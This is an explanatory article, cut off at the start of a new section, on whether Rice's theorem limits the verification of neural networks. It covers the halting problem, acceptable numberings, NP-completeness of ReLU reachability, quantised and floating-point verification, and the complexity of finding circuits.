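# Does Rice's theorem apply to neural networks?

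## What does Rice's theorem say, and when does it apply?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, can solve. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. He showed that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So there is no general method for checking whether a program meets its specification or does the same thing as another program.

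Neural networks run on computers, as programs do, and some writers have applied Rice's theorem to them. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses the theorem to argue that no verifier can certify that a sufficiently general AI system behaves safely on all possible inputs. A related argument starts from the proof that no perfect virus checker exists. Others reply that the theorem does not apply, because many networks do a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finish, and because every real computer has finite memory. Judging between these positions requires the exact statement of the theorem and a condition that short versions tend to omit.

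### Programs as Turing machines

The theorem concerns programs in a precise mathematical sense. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the contents of that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or changes state. A program in this sense is a finite table of rules that specify these actions.

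A machine with a very short table can do useful work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a machine that adds two numbers using four states plus a halting state. It represents the number *n* as *n* + 1 consecutive 1s, so the sum 3 + 4 starts out as four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0 and changes it to a 1, then returns to the left end and erases another 1. This leaves eight 1s, which represent 7.

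The definition of a Turing machine assumes an endless tape and no time limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these idealisations ensure that no function counts as uncomputable merely for lack of memory or time. As a result, some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. No computer that anyone could build can therefore solve a problem that Turing machines can't, but a problem they can solve may still be infeasible in practice.

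Turing also showed how to write any machine's rule table as a single whole number, and how to build one universal machine that reads another machine's table from its tape and reproduces that machine's behaviour. A program can therefore take another program as input, which makes it possible to pose questions about programs to an algorithm.

A program may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a *partial function*, which has a value only on the inputs where the program halts. Two programs compute the same partial function if, on each input, either both halt with the same output or both run forever. For any program, infinitely many others compute the same function, since a programmer can always add code that never runs.

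### The halting problem

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually halts on a given input.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable along these lines. Suppose that an algorithm H decides the halting problem. Then we can write a program Q that takes the description of a program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* halts when given its own description. Q loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When Q runs on its own description, it halts only if H has output that it doesn't, and it runs forever only if H has output that it halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no algorithm can decide the halting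 problem.

In 1936, Turing proved that no algorithm can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem exactly as hard as the halting problem. Textbooks generally also credit him with proving the halting problem undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither that problem nor the self-referential argument in his 1936 paper, whose machines he designed to run forever and print the digits of a number. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

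The halting problem is undecidable even for a fixed program with varying input if that program is a universal machine, because its input can contain the code of any other program. However, a problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many instances. For one program and one input, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct algorithm, even if nobody knows which.

### The theorem and its proof

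Every program can be assigned a number *e*, and φ(*e*) denotes the partial function that program number *e* computes. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) treats a property of programs as the set *P* of the numbers of all programs that have it.

- *P* is **non-trivial** if at least one program has the property and at least one program lacks it.
- *P* is **semantic** (Dantsin and Wolpert write "extensional") if programs that compute the same partial function always agree on it. In symbols: whenever φ(*m*) = φ(*n*), either *m* and *n* are both in *P* or neither is.

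Rice's theorem then reads: every non-trivial semantic property of Turing machines is undecidable.

Rice (1953) concluded in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no effective general method can extract from a program any information about the set of values the program produces over all its inputs.

The proof shows that an algorithm for deciding such a property could be used to decide the halting problem. Let *P* be a non-trivial semantic property, and suppose an algorithm D decides it. Let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume LOOP lacks *P*. (If LOOP has *P*, we can use the opposite property, which is also semantic and non-trivial, and which D decides with its answers swapped.) Because *P* is non-trivial, some program B has *P*.

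Now take any machine M and any input *w*, and write a new program T that does the following on an input *x*:

1. Run M on *w*, and ignore the result.
2. Run B on *x*, and output whatever B outputs.

If M halts on *w*, then T finishes step 1 on every input *x* and then does what B does. T computes the same partial function as B, and since *P* is semantic, T has the property. If M runs forever on *w*, then T never finishes step 1 on any input *x*, so it computes the same partial function as LOOP and lacks the property. Therefore, T has the property exactly when M halts on *w*.

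An algorithm can always write out T from M and *w* without running it. If D existed, we could give it the text of T and use its answer to determine whether M halts on *w*, for every M and every *w*. But no algorithm decides the halting problem, so D cannot exist.

The proof uses non-triviality to obtain the program B. Because the property is semantic, T has it when T computes the same function as B, even though the texts of T and B differ. The proof also requires T to belong to the same class of programs as B, which is always true for Turing machines. A class of devices too weak to run an arbitrary M as a preliminary step does not contain T, so the proof does not work for that class.

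### Which properties are semantic?

Whether a program outputs 7 on input 3 depends only on the function it computes, and some programs do while others do not. By Rice's theorem, this property is therefore undecidable for programs in general. In the proof's construction for this property, B ignores its input and prints 7, while T runs M on *w* and then prints 7. Anyone who could tell whether T outputs 7 on input 3 could tell whether M halts on *w*.

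"Halts within five steps on input 3" is not a semantic property, though it resembles one. If a program halts after four steps on input 3, adding ten idle steps at the beginning leaves the function it computes unchanged, but the program no longer halts within five steps. An algorithm can decide this property by running the program on input 3 for five steps and checking whether it has halted.

| Property of a program | Semantic? | Decidable for Turing machines in general? |
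|---|---|---|
| Outputs 7 on input 3 | Yes | No |
| Halts on every input | Yes | No |
| Gives similar outputs for similar inputs | Yes | No |
| Halts within five steps on input 3 | No | Yes |
| Has at most 100 states | No | Yes |
| Uses more than 500 tape squares on input 3 | No | Yes |
| Ever prints a given symbol, even in rough work | No | No |

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean giving similar outputs for similar inputs. Dantsin and Wolpert use it as their main example of a semantic property. They contrast it with running time, which is a property of the algorithm and can differ between two programs that compute the same function. Gumbau Mezquita's example of a structural property is a limit of 100 states, which anyone can check by reading the machine's description.

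The question about tape squares, which comes from lecture slides at Harvey Mudd College, is less obviously decidable because the machine may never halt. But a machine that stays within 500 squares has only finitely many combinations of state, head position and tape contents. An algorithm can run the machine until it halts, leaves the 500 squares or repeats a combination. If it repeats one, it will loop forever within those squares.

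The bottom row of the table shows that a property outside Rice's theorem can still be undecidable for another reason. Whether a machine ever prints a given symbol does not depend only on the function it computes, because the machine may print the symbol as rough work and erase it later. Rice's theorem therefore does not cover this question, but Turing proved it undecidable. Other properties outside the theorem may be easy to decide.

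Gumbau Mezquita counts AI safety among the semantic properties because safety concerns what a system does rather than how its source code is written. This is correct for requirements on a system's outputs. But Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that the system is Turing complete, meaning that it can compute everything Turing machines can, and that assumption needs a separate argument for any actual network.

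### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always halts, always answers yes or no, and is right about every program. A checking method can fall short of that standard in several ways and still be useful. Rice mentioned one of them right after his main result: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

The Busy Beaver problem shows that particular cases can be settled even when no algorithm settles every case. The number S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. No algorithm computes S(*n*) for every *n*. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because an *n*-state machine still running after S(*n*) steps will never halt. But *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025)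 proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof reduces the problem to 181,385,789 five-state machines and determines whether each one halts. Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs, checked the whole argument. The general techniques failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters its infinite loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

The problem is still open for machines with six states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, solving it would require determining whether a machine called Antihydra halts, which depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard question about repeating a simple arithmetical rule. Blanchard and colleagues cite a larger machine, with 748 states, that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never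 halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from the axioms themselves. Proofs about particular programs can therefore be very hard to find, and sometimes they require stronger axioms, but Rice's theorem is no reason to expect this of any particular program someone wants to check.

A checker may also answer "don't know". *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that take a Turing machine and output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, each specialised in one kind of endless behaviour. In most of the techniques behind the S(5) proof, the checker looks for a collection of configurations, each one being the machine's state, tape and position. The collection must include the starting configuration and no halting one, and the machine's rules must never lead out of it. If the checker finds such a collection, the machine runs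 forever. Otherwise, the checker reports UNKNOWN, because the machine might still run forever.

For a non-trivial semantic property, a checker that never errs and always halts must leave infinitely many programs undecided. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the correct answers for them and get a decider, which the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't identify the undecided programs. They may all be programs that no one would write, and a developer who designs software with the checker in mind can often avoid them.

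The remaining possibility is to give up the guarantee that the procedure halts. A procedure can confirm that a program outputs 7 on input 3 by running it on 3 and waiting. It answers yes if the program prints 7, but never halts if the program runs forever. The same approach works for "outputs 7 on at least one input" if the procedure alternates between inputs: it runs the program for one step on input 0, then two steps each on inputs 0 and 1, then three steps each on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. Every run eventually gets as many steps as it needs. The first theorem in Rice's paper establishes this case.

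No such procedure exists for the opposite property, "never outputs 7". If one did, running the two procedures side by side would decide whether a program ever outputs 7, which Rice's theorem rules out. Rice also proved a more general result about the set of outputs a program produces. If a non-trivial property of that set holds for a program with no outputs, no procedure can confirm the property in every case where it holds. A program with no outputs satisfies every requirement of the form "never produces a forbidden output". For programs in general, a search can therefore eventually expose any breach of such a requirement, but no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies.

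### The condition for other kinds of machine

So far the theorem covers only Turing machines. A neural network has a list of numerical weights in place of a table of rules, and its inputs are usually lists of numbers. Dantsin and Wolpert give a general form of the theorem that extends to other kinds of device on one condition. Number the devices, and write α(*e*) for the partial function that device number *e* computes, after coding its inputs and outputs as whole numbers. This list is an *acceptable numbering* if there are two algorithms, *f* and *g*, that always halt and satisfy the following for every number *e*:

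- α(*e*) = φ(*f*(*e*)), so that *f* translates each device into a Turing machine that computes the same function;
- φ(*e*) = α(*g*(*e*)), so that *g* translates each Turing machine into a device that computes the same function.

If both translations exist, every non-trivial semantic property of the devices is undecidable. Suppose an algorithm decides one. Given any Turing machine, translate it with *g* and apply the algorithm to the resulting device. This procedure decides a property of Turing machines. The property is semantic because *g* translates machines that compute the same function into devices that compute the same function. It is non-trivial because some device has the original property, some device lacks it, and *f* translates each into an equivalent Turing machine. Rice's theorem for Turing machines rules out such a procedure.

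For neural networks, the translation *f* is rarely in doubt. If the weights are fractions or whole numbers, a programmer can write a program that carries out the network's arithmetic exactly. The translation *g* is harder. For each kind of network, we have to check whether an algorithm can turn every program, including programs that run forever or use ever more memory, into a network of that kind that computes the same function. Dantsin and Wolpert prove that such an algorithm exists for their idealised class of recurrent networks.

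Where the condition fails, Rice's theorem does not apply, but the questions may still be undecidable. Some classes that fail it are easy to analyze. If programs can only print one built-in number and halt, not every Turing machine can be translated into one, and all the usual questions about them are easy. Rice's paper also includes a harder case, the primitive recursive functions. These are, roughly, the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. All such programs halt, so they cannot match the Turing machines that run forever. Yet Rice noted that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the set of values that these functions take. A class of networks that fails the condition therefore has to be studied separately.

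### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

Neural networks are built from a few operations on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The basic operations are adding two vectors, multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights, and applying a simple non-linear function, called the activation function, to each entry. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

In a *feed-forward network*, signals pass once through a fixed number of layers, from an input of fixed size to an output. A ReLU layer takes a vector *x*, multiplies it by a matrix *W*, adds a vector *b* of constants, and sets negative entries to zero:

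*h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

The result *h* is the input to the next layer, which has its own *W* and *b*. A very small network of this type computes the distance between two numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its single ReLU layer produces max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), and its output is their sum. For the inputs 5 and 2, the layer produces 3 and 0, and the output is 3.

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence of inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on. It applies the same layers at every step and carries a vector *h*, its state, from each step to the next. With ReLU, one step looks like this:

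*h*ₜ = max(0, *Wh*ₜ₋₁ + *Ux*ₜ + *b*)

Here the matrix *W* acts on the old state and the matrix *U* acts on the new input. Since *W*, *U* and *b* stay the same at every step, one fixed network can process sequences of any length. If the state is a single number that starts at 0, with *W* = *U* = 1 and *b* = 0, the network is a counter. The inputs 1, 1, 1, −1 take it through the states 1, 2, 3 and 2. With exact arithmetic, the count has no upper limit.

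A feed-forward network performs the same number of operations on every input and then stops, but a recurrent network needs a rule for when to stop. Dantsin and Wolpert's definition includes control instructions for this purpose and does not require the network to halt on every input.

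## Can the behaviour of a feed-forward network be decided, and at what cost?

An algorithm can decide most of the properties that engineers want to check in a feed-forward network with ReLU activations, but it may need an impractical amount of time. The basic problem is *reachability*, which means determining whether any input in a given input region leads to an output in a given output region. Linear inequalities such as *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1 describe the two regions. If the output region contains the outputs that a designer wants to rule out, the network is safe exactly when no such input exists.

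Testing can show that a network is unsafe, but it can't prove that a network is safe, because a region of inputs usually contains infinitely many points. A proof has to cover all of them at once, and the simple shape of the ReLU function makes this possible.

### One linear program for each on/off pattern

Let *z* be the number to which a neuron applies ReLU. If *z* is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs *z*. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are on, we know whether each one outputs *z* or 0, so the network becomes a linear function of its inputs. The pattern can also be written as a set of linear inequalities, with *z* ≥ 0 for each neuron that is on and *z* ≤ 0 for each one that is off.

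Reachability under a fixed pattern is therefore a linear program, which here means checking whether a list of linear inequalities has a common solution. Standard algorithms solve linear programs quickly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes the procedure for one pattern, which is to fix the neurons, combine the network's equations with the inequalities for the two regions, and solve. Repeating this for every pattern decides reachability for the whole network.

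A small network from a set of lecture notes, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, can serve as an example. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂)

*h*₃ = max(0, −*x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃

Suppose we want to know whether any input with *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1 leads to an output of at most 0.4. Three neurons have eight on/off patterns, and four of them matter:

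| *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Why the output can't be 0.4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₂ ≥ 0 | *x*₁ | *x*₁ ≤ 0.4 requires *x*₂ ≥ 0.6, but *x*₂ can't exceed *x*₁ |
| on, off, on | *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₂ ≤ 0 | *x*₁ | *x*₂ ≤ 0 requires *x*₁ ≥ 1 |
| off, on, off | *x*₂ ≥ *x*₁ and *x*₂ ≥ 0 | *x*₂ | *x*₂ ≤ 0.4 requires *x*₁ ≥ 0.6, but *x*₁ can't exceed *x*₂ |
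| off, off, on | *x*₂ ≥ *x*₁ and *x*₂ ≤ 0 | *x*₂ | Neither input is positive, so their sum can't reach 1 |

In the other four patterns, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are both on or both off, which happens only when *x*₂ is exactly 0. Then *x*₁ is at least 1, and so is the output. None of the eight linear programs has a solution, which proves that no input in the region gives an output of 0.4 or less. If we raise the limit to 0.6, the first program has the solution *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, which anyone can confirm by running the network. Both answers make sense, because the network computes the larger of its two inputs, and the larger of two numbers that add up to at least 1 is at least 0.5.

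A network with *n* ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ patterns. Because this number is finite, the procedure always halts with the right answer, so reachability for ReLU networks is decidable. The same procedure works for a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps.

### Other properties

Many requirements are more complicated than reachability. Bollig states them in *linear real arithmetic*, a formal language for statements about real numbers. Its formulas are built from linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", and they never multiply one unknown by another. A ReLU neuron can be written in this language because *y* = max(0, *z*) means that either *z* ≤ 0 and *y* = 0, or *z* > 0 and *y* = *z*. An algorithm can therefore translate a whole network into a formula.

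There is also an algorithm that decides whether any sentence of linear real arithmetic is true. Bollig's version writes real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and converts the formula into a finite-state machine that reads such strings. It then checks whether the machine accepts at least one string. Among the properties that become decidable in this way are:

- robustness, meaning that small changes to an input never change the network's classification;
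- fairness, in the sense that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature get the same decision;
- equivalence, meaning that a small network always gives the same classifications as the large one it replaces;
- correctness on an exact task, such as sorting a list of numbers.

Rice's theorem makes the corresponding properties undecidable for programs in general. Even for ReLU networks, a contrived property can be undecidable, such as "on input 0, the network outputs the number of a program that halts". For every whole number, some network ignores its input and outputs that number, so a method for deciding this property would solve the halting problem. But the difficulty comes entirely from the property, which no formula of linear real arithmetic can express.

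### Why the time can grow exponentially

Each additional neuron doubles the number of patterns. A network with 300 neurons, tiny by current standards, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Many patterns are impossible or irrelevant, as in the example, and a good algorithm skips them. No known algorithm skips enough of them in every case, and there is strong reason to think that none exists.

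The reason is that reachability is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. For reachability, the right on/off pattern is such a certificate, because a computer can check it by solving a single linear program. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. According to Alsmann and colleagues, several papers claimed that ReLU reachability is NP-complete before Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved it in 2021.

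The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Bollig works through this formula:

(*X*₁ or *X*₂ or *X*₃) and (not *X*₁ or *X*₂ or not *X*₃) and (not *X*₂ or *X*₃ or *X*₄)

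The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the first clause, it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃)

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. In the other clauses, a negated variable such as "not *X*₁" enters the sum as 1 − *x*₁. The network then adds up the values of the clauses, so its output is the number of true clauses. For the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 the output is 3, so this choice makes the whole formula true.

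The inputs can also be fractions, and setting every input to 0.5 would give every clause the value 1, whether or not the formula has a solution. To prevent this, the network has an extra output for each input *x*:

max(0, *x* − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − *x*) − 0.5

This is 0 only when *x* is 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 3 and all the extra outputs 0. Whether such an input exists is a reachability question. The network needs one ReLU neuron for each clause and two for each variable, eleven in all. Because the network grows only in proportion to the formula, a fast algorithm for reachability would solve 3-SAT fast.

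Deciding whether some input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, and such an input is easy to check once found. Deciding whether no such input exists is coNP-complete, and for some networks every proof that none exists may be extremely long.

These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, unlike trained networks, so a particular trained network may be much easier to check. But the hard cases do not depend on finely tuned weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding small random noise to every weight does not make exact verification easy on average.

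### Unknown inputs and unknown weights

Reachability is the question of whether there is an input of a certain kind, and robustness is the question of whether something holds for all inputs. Some requirements combine the two, as when an auditor asks whether, for every applicant in one group, there is an applicant in another group who gets nearly the same score.

Wurm gives a general method for classifying such questions by difficulty. A fixed network's weights are known constants, so only the inputs and the neurons' values are unknown. Each neuron can then be described by a short formula that adds unknowns and multiplies them by constants. Together, these form a formula of linear real arithmetic (also called "real addition") whose length is proportional to the network's size. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty of deciding such sentences depends on how often "there is" and "for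 all" alternate. Sentences with only one of them are in NP or coNP. Each alternation moves the problem up one level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes of decidable problems that starts with NP and coNP.

Many practical questions are at the lowest level. In credit scoring and insurance pricing, regulators require that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Checking this for a ReLU network is coNP-complete, as are proving that the network can't produce a forbidden output and checking one common definition of fairness. The auditor's question and the search for some kinds of hidden backdoor are at the second level.

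This argument fails if the weights are unknown too. Engineers face that situation when radiation or an attacker flips bits in a chip's memory, or when analogue hardware stores weights imprecisely. They may ask whether any change within a given tolerance could cause an unsafe output. If a signal of 1 passes through two connections with uncertain weights *p* and *q*, it arrives as *pq*, a product of two unknowns, which real addition cannot express.

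Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which makes it equivalent in difficulty to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are decidable, because Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for real arithmetic with multiplication, but researchers believe that they are harder than the problems in NP. The result holds even for networks with no activation function, although linear programming solves the standard input questions for those networks in polynomial time. A tighter tolerance does not make the problem easier. Wurm's proof relies on some weights appearing on two connections, as in image-processing networks. The case where every connection has its own weight is open.

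### Smooth activation functions

ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of straight pieces. Other common activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, are smooth curves defined using the exponential function *e*ˣ. No finite list of linear cases describes them exactly.

Nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable in general for networks that may use ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Bollig shows that this question is equivalent to Tarski's question of whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

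Borderline cases cause the difficulty. A computer can calculate a tanh network's output to any number of digits. If the highest possible output is 0.8999, enough digits will show that it stays below 0.9. But if the highest possible output is exactly 0.9, the calculation may produce 0.9000… forever without showing whether the output reaches 0.9 or falls just short.

Allowing a small tolerance removes this obstacle. Take a box of inputs with fixed lower and upper limits, and choose a tolerance δ, say 0.01. Instead of asking whether the output can reach 0.9, we accept either of two answers: "no input reaches 0.9" or "some input reaches at least 0.89". If the highest output lies between 0.89 and 0.9, both are true and the algorithm may give either. It works as follows:

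1. From the weights, calculate a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves. Such a limit exists because tanh never changes faster than its own input.
2. Cover the box with a grid of points so fine that the output at any input differs from the output at some grid point by at most δ/4.
3. Calculate the output at every grid point with an error of at most δ/4.
4. If any calculated value is at least 0.9 − δ/2, answer that some input reaches 0.89. Otherwise, answer that no input reaches 0.9.

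If some input produces an output of at least 0.9, a nearby grid point has an output of at least 0.9 − δ/4, and its calculated value passes the test in step 4. Conversely, any grid point that passes the test has a true output of at least 0.9 − 3δ/4, which is above 0.89. The approximate question is therefore decidable without assuming any unproved conjecture. However, this algorithm is not practical, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

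### Quantised networks

Computers approximate real numbers with finitely many bits. A *quantised* network uses a fixed number of bits for each number, often eight, to save time and energy. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm can run it on every one and record the outputs in a table. Any property of the network's input–output behaviour that an algorithm can check from the complete table is therefore decidable, whatever activation function the network uses.

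Exhaustive checking works for very small input spaces. A single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can run through quickly. But a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with eight bits per pixel has 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits. There are 2⁶²⁷² such images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, far too many for any computer to check.

Some algorithms do better than exhaustive checking, but quantisation does not make the worst case easy. Alsmann and colleagues prove that reachability is NP-complete for quantised networks. The certificate is now the input itself, which can be checked by running the network on it and looking at the output. The problem remains NP-hard because the 3-SAT construction uses only numbers such as 0, ½ and 1, which low-precision arithmetic can represent exactly.

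An earlier result seemed to show that quantised networks are harder than this. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying them is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time, and PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as all of these. Alsmann and colleagues find that the extra difficulty appears only in certain versions of the problem:

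| Description of the network | Linear specifications | Bit-level specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, with a separate bit width for fixed-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, with a separate bit width for general floating-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, possibly harder |

A bit-level specification can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, for example by requiring the last bit of an output to be 0. When the bit width is given as a separate number, an algorithm may have to deal with inputs that are exponentially longer than the description of the problem. For example, a bit width of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but it makes every input value a million bits long.

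Henzinger and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to quantisation, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specifications. The table shows that the extra difficulty requires both a separate bit width and bit-level specifications, so neither explanation is sufficient on its own. The NP-complete case is relevant for a network that already runs on 8-bit or 32-bit hardware.

### Finding circuits inside a network

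Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network produces its behaviour by looking for *circuits*, small groups of neurons responsible for a particular behaviour. Two networks can compute the same function with different circuits, so having a small circuit is not a semantic property. Rice's theorem therefore does not address this search, even for classes of machines to which it applies.

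*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies two decision problems for ReLU networks with a yes-or-no output. The first is to decide whether some group of at most *u* neurons gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. The second is to decide whether some such group matches the whole network on every input. Both problems are NP-hard, but they are decidable because a network contains finitely many groups of neurons and an algorithm can test each one.

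One of Adolfi and colleagues' proofs starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains *k* points that are all connected to each other. They build a network with a neuron for each point and each connection of the graph, plus two more. The graph has a clique of *k* points exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons. For a clique of three points, the circuit has three neurons for the connections, three for the points and the two extra ones, or eight in total. The circuit problem is hard even though the algorithm has full access to the weights. They also show that approximate versions of it are intractable.

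Practical methods avoid these results by solving easier problems. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which finds circuits in language models in polynomial time. Unless fast algorithms exist for all problems in NP, no polynomial-time method can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network, but CircuitLasso may still find useful circuits.

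### What current tools can verify

Verification tools for neural networks face the same worst case, but they rarely need to try every pattern. The most effective ones combine *bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. Bound propagation calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, from the ranges of its inputs. If the output's range contains no forbidden values, the property holds. If the range is too wide to tell, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, for example by treating one neuron as on and then as off, and recalculates the ranges for each case.

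The network that computes the larger of two numbers shows why both bounding and splitting into cases are useful. Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can exceed 1.5. Then *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each at most 1, and *h*₃ is 0, so simple bounds give an output of at most 2, which is too loose to answer the question. Splitting on whether *h*₁ is on or off answers it with two cases instead of eight. If *h*₁ is off, the output is *x*₂. If it is on, the output is (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂ = *x*₁. Both are at most 1, so the output cannot exceed 1.5.

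With such methods, the best tools can verify some properties of networks with more than a million neurons, but networks with more than a few million remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). The typical property is robustness around one given input, such as a single photograph. In such a small region, many neurons are always on or always off, which leaves fewer cases to check. Proving something about all possible photographs is much harder, and it first requires a mathematical statement of what the right output is. Bollig points out that someone who could specify exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network.

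Tools for quantised networks started further behind, but they have also improved. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, but they also made existing methods up to three orders of magnitude faster in their tests.

### Why a proof can fail for the deployed network

Most of these tools analyse a network as a function on exact real numbers. The deployed program usually uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, and rounds after every operation. A property can therefore hold for the exact function but fail for the program.

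Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, an activation function that divides *x* by |*x*| + 1. With exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the input 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994. A proof that the exact function never decreases therefore doesn't carry over to the 32-bit code.

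The order of operations also matters. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Working from left to right can give 0, because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

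A verifier can account for its own rounding errors and still miss this problem. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the output of the exact network yet fail to bound the output of the deployed one. The differences can be large enough to matter in practice. Henzinger and colleagues cite Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who found inputs that fooled the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved the exact version robust.

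The deployed network's behaviour is still decidable, because it has finitely many inputs and, even if the order of additions varies, finitely many possible orders. The obstacle is again the amount of computation needed. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which can reason about floating-point code, on 912 small C programs containing neural networks or parts of them. The largest network had about 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned correct verdicts in 11% of cases and incorrect ones in 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

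Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a constant number of digits after the point, may avoid the problem. Szász and colleagues note that it allows quantisation with a known limit on the rounding error, so a verifier can include the error in its bounds and prove properties of the network that actually runs.

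## Is termination what makes feed-forward networks decidable?

People often explain the decidability of feed-forward networks by the fact that these networks always finish. The argument has three steps:

1. The proof of Rice's theorem relies on the halting problem.
2. Feed-forward networks always halt.
3. Therefore, no question about its behaviour is undecidable.

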